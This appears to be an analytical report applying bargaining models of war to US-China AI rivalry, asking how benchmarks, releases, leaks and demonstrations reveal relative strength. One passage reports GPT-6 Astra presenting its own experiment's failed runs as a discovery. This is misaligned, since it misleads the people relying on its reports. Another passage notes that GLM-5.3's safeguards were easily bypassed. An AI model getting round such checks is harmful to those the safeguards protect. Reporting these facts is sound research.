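In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies had little evidence to test this claim, and some of their estimates put the Soviet force at several hundred intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

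American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding large numbers of missiles, but they had covered only parts of it. In August 1960 the Americans recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights before it. Estimates of the Soviet missile force fell as more film came in. In September 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 10 to 25, and later evidence suggests there were fewer than ten. The United States already had several times as many.

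The Soviet leaders knew they were behind in this race, and many Americans mistakenly thought the United States was, so the rivals were not mutually optimistic. To apply the bargaining formula, suppose the Americans put their chance of prevailing in a confrontation at 40%, and the Soviet leaders correctly put theirs at 30%. The estimates add up to 70%, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. After the photographs, the American estimate rises to 70% and the sum to 100%. The bargaining range narrows because the photographs corrected excessive pessimism.

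The photographs did not slow the race at first. Kennedy had sped up American missile programmes in early 1961 and did not reverse this when the gap turned out not to exist, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, turned down the air force's requests for far more missiles. In October 1961 the administration publicly told the Soviet Union that it knew how strong each side was, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff. The following year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians think was partly an attempt to reduce the American lead cheaply. After that failed, the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles in large numbers.

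The United States stopped adding launchers for intercontinental missiles in 1967, when it had a little over 1,000, and the Soviet Union overtook it at the end of the decade. In 1972 the two countries agreed to freeze the number of their launchers. Each used satellites to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites had quickly corrected the Americans' mistake about Soviet strength, but the agreement came eleven years later, after a large Soviet build-up.

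## Do public benchmarks and product releases show rivals where they stand?

AI rivals have far more published evidence about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1957. Testers rank new models in public, and people can use many of them. Whether this evidence can bring rivals' estimates of their relative strength closer together depends on how closely it resembles the evidence from a battle. The war models suggest that four properties let a battle correct beliefs.

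First, both sides see the result of a battle. In Smith and Stam's model, the rivals' estimates converge because both add the same battles to their records. Second, the result is hard to fake, since a weak army can't keep winning. Third, the result bears on the outcome of the war, because the strength that wins one battle helps to win the next, and in Slantchev's model each battle also moves the front. Fourth, a general who denies losing a battle has still lost the soldiers and the ground, and will probably lose more by keeping to the same plan.

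Rendall and colleagues apply Fearon's theory to AI, but no author seems to have compared benchmarks and releases with battles in this way, so the comparison is this report's own, based on the war literature.

### What a benchmark result is worth

Benchmarks are public, and they give rivals precise results faster than war usually does. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) the same day. It gave the model 61 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. That was five points below Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released two days earlier.

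People in rival countries also read the same rankings. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, cites Artificial Analysis's rankings as evidence that Chinese models are close to the best. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News for American readers, uses the same company's rankings.

A stream of such results could correct a mistaken rival quickly, but only if the tests are independent of each other. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that it is ahead, and each test puts the stronger developer first 70% of the time. If three independent tests all put this developer second, its confidence should drop to 24%. But if the three tests share so many questions that they always agree, they count as one test, and its confidence should drop only to 63%. Dozens of published scores may therefore provide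 much less evidence than they seem to.

A test also stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on level 4 of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. A rival with a much stronger model could beat the FrontierMath score by at most two points and could not beat the ExploitBench score at all. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar point about contamination, which happens when models have seen a test's questions during training. Most of the information such a test can still provide comes from the few questions that are both hard and unfamiliar.

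A company can also ignore a poor score much more easily than a country can ignore a defeat in war, because it loses no territory and can usually find another test on which it comes first. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overall but ahead of it in robotics and in building interactive 3D scenes.

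### How developers game the rankings

For several years the best-known ranking of AI models was Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these votes and found that the Arena let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

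Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions raises a model's score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck in the voting moves each version's score up or down by about 10 points. If these errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes against its opponent. This advantage is small, but it can change the ranking when several models have similar scores.

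A developer can gain more by training on the kind of requests that visitors make. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (ones whose trained weights anyone can download and run) had together received less than a third. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had competed in the Arena and felt disadvantaged.

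The Llama 4 model that came second in the Arena was an experimental version Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the model people could download. The Arena's organisers said within days that Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the downloadable model, it came 32nd.

Even an honest ranking based on user votes may measure the wrong thing. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such votes reflect how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, rather than how well the model would do on long and consequential tasks.

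Some benchmarks keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Some of the open models' apparent progress may therefore come from familiarity with public tests, although the private tests may also happen to cover skills at which open models are weaker.

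Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also evaluate Chinese models and publish their findings. Neither has a product to sell or lets developers choose which scores it publishes.

But a secret test gives up some of the openness that makes a battle convincing. Chinese officials cannot check questions they have not seen, and they have reason to suspect an American agency of wanting to report an American lead. American officials would be just as suspicious of a secret test in Beijing. A battle needs no secrecy, because an enemy who watches every move still cannot fake a victory. Outside reviewers could help if both sides trusted them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has started to review benchmarks. Of the eight covered by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it verified one, judged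 three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Measures that disagree

Honest testers also reach different answers. Testers often express a model's position as the time since the best closed model reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made this comparison on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap between open and closed models is therefore only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States.

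Other measures give larger gaps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models' hacking and computer security skills and found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more estimates, including one based on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

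| Who measured the gap | What they compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
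| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Some of this disagreement arises only because the lag was measured to different dates. AISI counted back from the day each open model came out, while Barry counted back from October, about two months after the release of GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart place that model's score between those of two OpenAI models from March and April, so it was roughly four or five months behind when it came out in August, well within AISI's range. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. It grew to 93 days over the next month, although neither Kimi nor the model it matched had changed.

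The measured gap depends on the choice of test, even after dates are adjusted. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin warned against taking this seriously, because the average gap across 18 of the company's tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the day Raschka published his figures, the gap was still about three months. A Chinese official who looked only at the main index's trend in June would have expected China to have caught up by then.

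Gaps in points or percentages are harder to interpret because test scores have no natural unit, so a 3% gap could be trivial or large. China Daily quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. The same article quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. Both sources may be correct for the tests they used.

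The two leading American companies are no easier to compare. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) points out that Anthropic's five-point lead in September came from an old version of Artificial Analysis' index, and that the models tied on the new one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model was slightly ahead on Epoch's general index but behind on its software engineering index. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing a chart or planning an experiment, and graded the results by the standards for human employees.

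| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, old version | 66 | 61 |
| Artificial Analysis, new version | 53 | 53 |
| Epoch's general index | 164 | 166 |
| Epoch's software engineering index | 167 | 164 |
| Epoch's own work | 65% | 65% |

Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, took the top two places on Epoch's general index. But when Hong tested them and four other models on Epoch's work tasks (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), none met Epoch's standard for employees. Testers disagree about which of the two is better. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November. On 26 November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026), though they thought it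 was bad at software engineering.

With this much choice, both companies could honestly believe that they were ahead, just as the attacker who counts territory and the defender who counts casualties can both believe they are winning. Hong and colleagues attribute part of the difference between benchmarks and real work to test designers' preference for tasks that are easy to grade. In one open-ended task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which made 22% of the runs in its experiment fail, and then reported the failures as a discovery about the models it was studying. A test with a single correct answer at the end would seldom reveal this kind of mistake.

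The disagreements are still small compared with those rivals might have without any tests. Every estimate in the first table puts open models between three and ten months behind. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that Chinese models had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and were now two to three months behind. Anyone who believes the gap is three years, or that Chinese models have taken a clear lead, has to reject all of this evidence. Benchmarks could probably prevent an error as large as the missile gap, at least about released models.

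### What a release adds

A release is harder to fake than a score because the developer has to hand over the model itself. People found out about Meta's Arena entry partly because they could compare it with the version they had downloaded. A rival can also design its own tests. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, CAISI and researchers at Anthropic each assessed its hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks on software without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI lists a report from the following month in which the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

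When Anthropic, an American company, tests a model from the Chinese company Z.ai and finds it dangerous, its conclusion is more convincing than Z.ai's own advertising would be. Anthropic has an interest in the finding, since it sells a competing product with stricter safeguards. But Z.ai, or anyone else with enough computing power, can repeat the tests.

Closed models are harder to inspect because a rival can send them questions but cannot study their weights, and the developer can refuse the rival access. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations that defend software. A release also does not reveal how far a company has got with its internal models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the published scores earlier in private.

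Users also notice problems that benchmarks miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, summarised reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra ten days after Artificial Analysis had ranked it second. Most users were unhappy with it, finding it brilliant at very hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to use, and promised to prioritise this.

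Altman had good reason to take the problem seriously because unhappy customers can leave, which makes a failed release harder to ignore than a bad test score. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models from different companies, in the 30 days to early October 2026. It processed about 85 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). A competitor that lost this business would find the loss hard to explain away.

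However, sales depend on price as well as strength. Chinese companies often charge much less than their American rivals, and a cheap model may win customers from a more capable one. Sales are directly relevant if the prize is lasting commercial leadership, and a release then resembles a battle that moves the front. But if the prize is a decisive military advantage, a government may reasonably ignore which chatbot is popular, and it can keep funding a company that is losing customers. Releases should therefore do more to correct companies' beliefs than governments'.

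A release can strengthen rivals as well as inform them, because developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. ABC News reports that the American government has accused Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". An AI developer that releases its best model to show its strength may therefore narrow its own lead. This gives it a stronger motive for secrecy than Japan had in 1904, since Russia could not have built a better army just by watching Japanese manoeuvres.

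Distillation also makes the follower's results harder to interpret. A company that comes close to the leader by training on the leader's answers has shown that it can follow quickly, but not that it could get there first or keep making progress if the leader stopped releasing models.

### How long a ranking lasts

Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, surprised Silicon Valley when Moonshot released it in July 2026. ABC News reports that it came third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models.

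Third place made Kimi K3 look closer to the best closed models than it was. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind them when its weights came out, which is typical of leading open models over the past two years. Its later ninth place understated Moonshot's strength. The lower rank reflected the models that several companies had released since July, and it revealed very little about what Moonshot could build next. By November, Moonshot again had the best open-weight model, which was only 64 days behind at release.

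Google's position changed almost as fast. Its early September model scored 157 on Epoch's general index, and the one it released publicly on 13 October scored 166. According to Mantell and Stewart, this brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap between open and closed models that "resets every release cycle".

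Even the scale of an index can change. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points in early September and 53 on a revised version of its index within a week. By November, it rated the model about level with one that scored 57. Raschka avoided this problem with a separate index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of AI models into eras and uses different benchmarks for each, since a test that separates the best models in one era may be too easy in the next.

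Battle results go out of date too, and Min found that recent battles predict negotiations better than the record of the whole war. But Kimi K3 fell six places in about two months, while the Korean armistice talks lasted two years. If two governments took that long to negotiate a joint slowdown, the companies' ranking could change many times during the talks.

This affects when rivals will want to talk. Slantchev argued that a state would rather win a battle just before it negotiates. A developer or government would likewise prefer to bargain soon after a strong release, and one that has slipped in the rankings can expect to do better by waiting for its next model. Each can treat its good months as its true position and dismiss its bad months as temporary. An average over a year or more would be harder to dismiss and, as Dborin's flat five-month average suggests, steadier.

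### Whether today's leader will win

Rivals can learn about a war from a battle only if the battle tests a strength that will still matter at the end. How much an AI lead matters likewise depends on what can happen before the race ends. Suppose luck and unexpected discoveries are equally likely to shift the lead in either direction over the rest of the race, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of about six months. A developer three months ahead today then has a 69% chance of finishing first, and one seven months ahead has an 88% chance.

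The leader might believe an estimate that puts its lead at seven months, while the follower believes one that puts it at three. The leader then thinks it has an 88% chance of winning, and the follower thinks it has a 31% chance. These add up to 119%, so a deal is possible only if racing would cost the two of them at least 19% of the prize combined. If the race has four times as long to run, the typical shift doubles to twelve months, and the same estimates give the leader 72% and the follower 40%, a total of 112%. Agreement about who is ahead today matters less when the end is further away, because the lead is a weaker guide to who will win.

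Rivals also have to predict how quickly each will improve. Computing power is one reason to expect the American lead to grow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold per year, so future purchases could matter more than what either country owns now. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China still had to catch up in advanced chips and original research.

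Other evidence favours China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, notes that the food delivery company Meituan trained a competitive model entirely on Chinese chips. He suggests that looking for one Chinese company to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic may be a mistake, because China has dozens of developers and different ones might lead in different fields. If so, a ranking of individual models will understate the country's strength. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term result for open models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment.

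AI-assisted research could make a small lead grow. If the leader's models let it do research 10% faster than its rival for two years, it would gain 2.4 months, and a three-month lead would become 5.4 months. If the speed advantage also grew with the lead, the gap could widen much faster. But if the follower can distil each new model soon after its release, the gap may never widen. A ranking of released models measures neither effect, since it compares what developers have already built.

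Two governments could accept every published score and still be mutually optimistic. American officials might reason that China remains months behind even after copying American models, and that a sevenfold advantage in computing power will eventually be decisive. Chinese officials might reason that their companies have come within months of the frontier with a seventh of the computing power, and will pass it once they have enough chips of their own. Another benchmark would not settle this disagreement, because each side could explain the new score in the same way.

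## What leaks and demonstrations reveal about unreleased models

Public scores leave out developers' internal models, which may matter most. If these models speed up AI research, they help determine who will be ahead next year. Rivals learn about them only from leaks, the few inspectors that developers let in, and whatever developers choose to show.

### How far ahead the internal models are

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that see each other's progress only after a fixed delay, when a new model comes out. As evidence of such a delay, the paper cites a May 2026 risk report in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined developers' internal use of AI agents.

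METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article published two days later, METR's appendix lists four models that Anthropic had never released. Anthropic finished one in 2022 and the other three between July and October 2026. The newest, Model 4, scored 178.6 on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 174.5 and 172.5 for the public models Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was therefore about twice Opus 5.5's lead over Mythos 5.1.

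The delay before release varies a lot. In early December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a chart of the company's models since 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the chart ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The oldest had stayed internal for at least three months, and the newest scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. SmarterX, a company that advises businesses on AI, estimates that leading developers are 6 to 12 months ahead of what the public understands. Anthropic's dates suggest that its internal models are ahead of its released ones by less than that, but public understanding may also lag behind the released models.

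A release delay of a few months also hides more progress than it used to. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a six-month delay did before. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. The internal models rule that out, but rivals could not see them.

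Anthropic's public statements were a slightly misleading substitute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it left out that Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

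METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. In a filing for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Such a filing is better evidence than a blog post because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its review.

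### What leaks got right and wrong

Most leaks come from people with a motive. An employee may want to warn the public, take revenge or raise the value of their shares, and a company may plant a flattering story. Rivals usually cannot tell which motive is behind a leak, and they can check the story only when the model is released.

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees found it was not reliably better at coding. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was expensive to run and weaker at mathematics and coding than OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service that July.

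The leak was accurate about Orion, but many readers took it as a sign that progress at OpenAI, or in AI generally, was coming to an end. A month later OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model far better at mathematics than any before it. A rival that had relaxed after reading about Orion would have underestimated OpenAI by watching the wrong project.

One such story should change a rival's mind only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a strong developer and a weak one each have four big projects, and each project has a 25% chance of disappointing at the strong developer and a 50% chance at the weak one. At least one project will then disappoint 68% of the time at the strong developer and 94% of the time at the weak one. If reporters always hear about a disappointment, a rival that initially thought a developer equally likely to be strong or weak should become only 58% sure that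 it is weak.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked information about its Mythos model. According to SmarterX, the leak exposed about 3,000 unpublished items, including draft blog posts and details of the model, and shares of major cybersecurity companies fell by 6% to 9%. Anthropic had presumably written the drafts to promote the model, but nobody had chosen the leaked documents to impress a rival.

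METR tested an early version of Mythos the same month. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the model could complete about half of the tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours. The true task length could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, because the model was reaching the limits of METR's tests. So the leaked claim that Mythos was unusually strong was correct.

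The leak was a worse guide to Anthropic's lead, because relative strength depends on both rivals and a leak usually reveals only one. That April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Tests by AISI, reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, suggested that it was only slightly worse than Mythos at cyberattacks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI was therefore probably close behind when Mythos leaked, but its own work had not leaked.

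Leaks about Chinese developers can mislead in the same way as the Orion story. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. The delay was indeed long, as DeepSeek did not release its next major model, V4, until April 2026. But Transformer reports that DeepSeek itself estimated V4 was only three to six months behind the leading models. That estimate is more believable than a boast, since a company has little to gain from exaggerating how far behind it is.

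In all three cases, the leak was roughly right about the model or project it described. The mistakes came from treating one model as a measure of the whole developer, or of its lead. Some overestimated the developer and others underestimated it, so a rival could not correct for them by discounting every leak. But three well-known cases cannot show how often leaks are wrong, especially since people tend to forget leaks that came to nothing.

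### Showing results without showing the model

Developers also deliberately demonstrate unreleased models. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%. Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released the following April and got about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different set of questions, which outsiders could not have checked in December.

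A mathematical proof is much better evidence. Anyone with the right training can check it, by hand or by computer, without access to the model that wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The website Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error. A weak developer could not have produced the remaining manuscripts just by exaggerating its model's abilities.

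The number of failures matters too. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. A model with a third of that success rate could have produced as many results from 12,000 problems. A rival who doesn't know the number of attempts can tell that the model can produce these proofs, but not how reliably. Even a complete record wouldn't show how much skill at proofs helps a developer build better AI or a government win a war.

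The cryptography announcement of December 2026 gave rivals much less to check. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates would have helped rivals estimate how far ahead the internal models were.

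Some evidence still supports the statement. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer, quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which costs money and would make little sense as a bluff. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States, though Beijing may give less weight to the word of an American ally.

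Officials also described the danger differently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. A rival can infer that both companies' internal models are good at breaking codes and that neither is far ahead of the other, but not how good they are.

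Rivals might also try to infer weakness from a developer's silence, but in spring 2026 this would have misled them. If demonstrations had no drawbacks, the strongest developer would show what it had, the next strongest would do the same so as not to look weaker than it was, and eventually only the weakest would keep quiet. That spring, OpenAI was publicising an internal model's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, while Anthropic, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #162*, had chosen not to take part in such displays. Although mathematics was one of Anthropic's weaker subjects, the company had Mythos at the time.

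### Why a strong rival may keep quiet

Silence is hard to interpret because a strong rival may hide its strength, as Japan did in 1904, so that its opponent cannot prepare for it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long, examines how states weigh such secrecy against the chance to deter an opponent.

A state with a secret weapon might have a 75% chance of winning a war, while its opponent, unaware of the weapon, thinks the chances are even. If the prize is 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, the state expects 65 from a war and its opponent expects 40, so no deal can satisfy both. If the state reveals the weapon and the opponent cannot counter it, they might agree to split the prize 75–25. But if the opponent's countermeasures reduce the state's chance to 60%, the state can expect only about 60 from a deal, so it would rather keep the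 secret and fight. With these numbers, the state gains by revealing the weapon only if its chance of winning stays above 65%.

This fits what OpenAI and Anthropic did. OpenAI could publish its manuscripts in full because a rival gains little from reading a proof about prime numbers. But any spy agency could use a method for breaking codes, so the companies revealed only that weaknesses existed. Even this disclosure was a loss for the American government, which might have used the weaknesses for its own spying. The discovery becomes less useful for attack as others switch to newer encryption, but American systems become safer.

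AI developers also have to protect their training methods, since rivals could copy these just as they distil released models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An inspector like METR may be able to confirm a developer's strength without revealing where it comes from. Japan had no way to do this in 1904. But a Chinese rival may not trust METR, which is American and had to let Anthropic remove information from its report.

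Developers can also give a few outsiders access to a model. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found several cases in the first five months of 2026 in which developers released models only to selected users. These users can confirm that a model is strong, and companies in rival countries cannot easily copy it. But rival governments have to rely on what the users report.

Some disclosures contain numbers that rivals cannot use. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one from that month. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply. 机器之心 describes such loss curves as among developers' most sensitive secrets. Yet two companies' losses are comparable only if their models predict the same text and the companies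 calculate the loss the same way, and outsiders cannot check the figures without the models.

Around the same time, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company uses. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If he is right, a rival that estimated Anthropic's strength from its chip supply would have misjudged how the company achieved its results.

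### When testing your own strength prevents a deal

The models of war discussed so far take private information as given. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, study what happens when a state must spend resources to learn how strong it is, for instance through a secret exercise or weapons test. In their model, rival 2 can first test its own strength. Rival 1 then makes one offer without knowing whether rival 2 ran the test. If rival 2 refuses the offer, they fight.

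Suppose both rivals think rival 2 has a 50% chance of winning a prize of 100, but the true chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Fighting would cost each of them 15. If neither could test the true figure, rival 1 would offer 35, rival 2 would accept, and they would never fight.

That offer gives rival 2 a reason to test itself. Half the time it will discover that it is stronger than average and would do better by 10, on average, if it refused, so the test is worth 5 to it. If rival 1 is sure that rival 2 has run the test, its best offer is 45, which rival 2 will refuse only if its chance of winning is above 60%. But against an offer of 45, the test is worth only 1.25. If the test costs between 1.25 and 5, rival 2 will sometimes test itself, and rival 1 has to make its offer without knowing whether it has.

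| Cost of the test | Chance that rival 2 tests itself | Rival 1's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.25 | 100% | 45 | 25% |
| 2.8 | 89% | 40 | 33% |
| Just under 5 | 80% | 35 | 40% |
| Over 5 | 0% | 35 | 0% |

War is most likely when the test takes considerable resources but is still worth running. Rival 2 then tests itself a little less often than it would if the test took few resources, but rival 1 also becomes less generous, which has a larger effect on the likelihood of war. Gibilisco and colleagues find the same overall pattern when the losses from fighting are small compared with the uncertainty, but for a different reason. In that case, rival 1 sometimes makes a low offer meant for an opponent that has tested itself and may have found that it is weak. An opponent that has not run the test refuses the offer, and they fight by accident.

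The theory fits the testing of a finished AI model better than it fits a training run. A test in the theory reveals a state's strength without changing it, and may show the state that it is weaker than it thought. A training run also makes the developer stronger. Gibilisco and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier models of secret arming, including one by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states deliberately keep their opponents guessing. A secret training run involves both learning one's own strength and arming in secret.

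Testing a finished model costs little compared with training it, and developers have to do it anyway before selling the model. Rivals should therefore assume that a developer knows how good its internal models are, as in the first row of the table. The more dangerous middle rows better describe expensive experiments, such as a large trial run to test whether a new training method works. A rival may not know whether the developer has run the experiment, let alone what the result was.

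AI rivals also rarely face a single offer that they must accept or fight over. A government that refuses a joint slowdown can keep building and negotiate again later, so refusing is less final than in the bargaining model. But the reason for refusing can be the same. An American or Chinese official who has just seen an excellent internal result may reject terms that seemed fair a month earlier, and the other side will not know why.

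If both rivals in the example could see the result of the test, they would settle every time. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery. Uncertainty about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict at first, and later battlefield demonstrations reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs closer together. Those demonstrations showed everyone what a cannon did to a wall, whereas a proof by an unreleased model shows only one of the model's abilities, and the developer still knows much more than its rivals about the rest.

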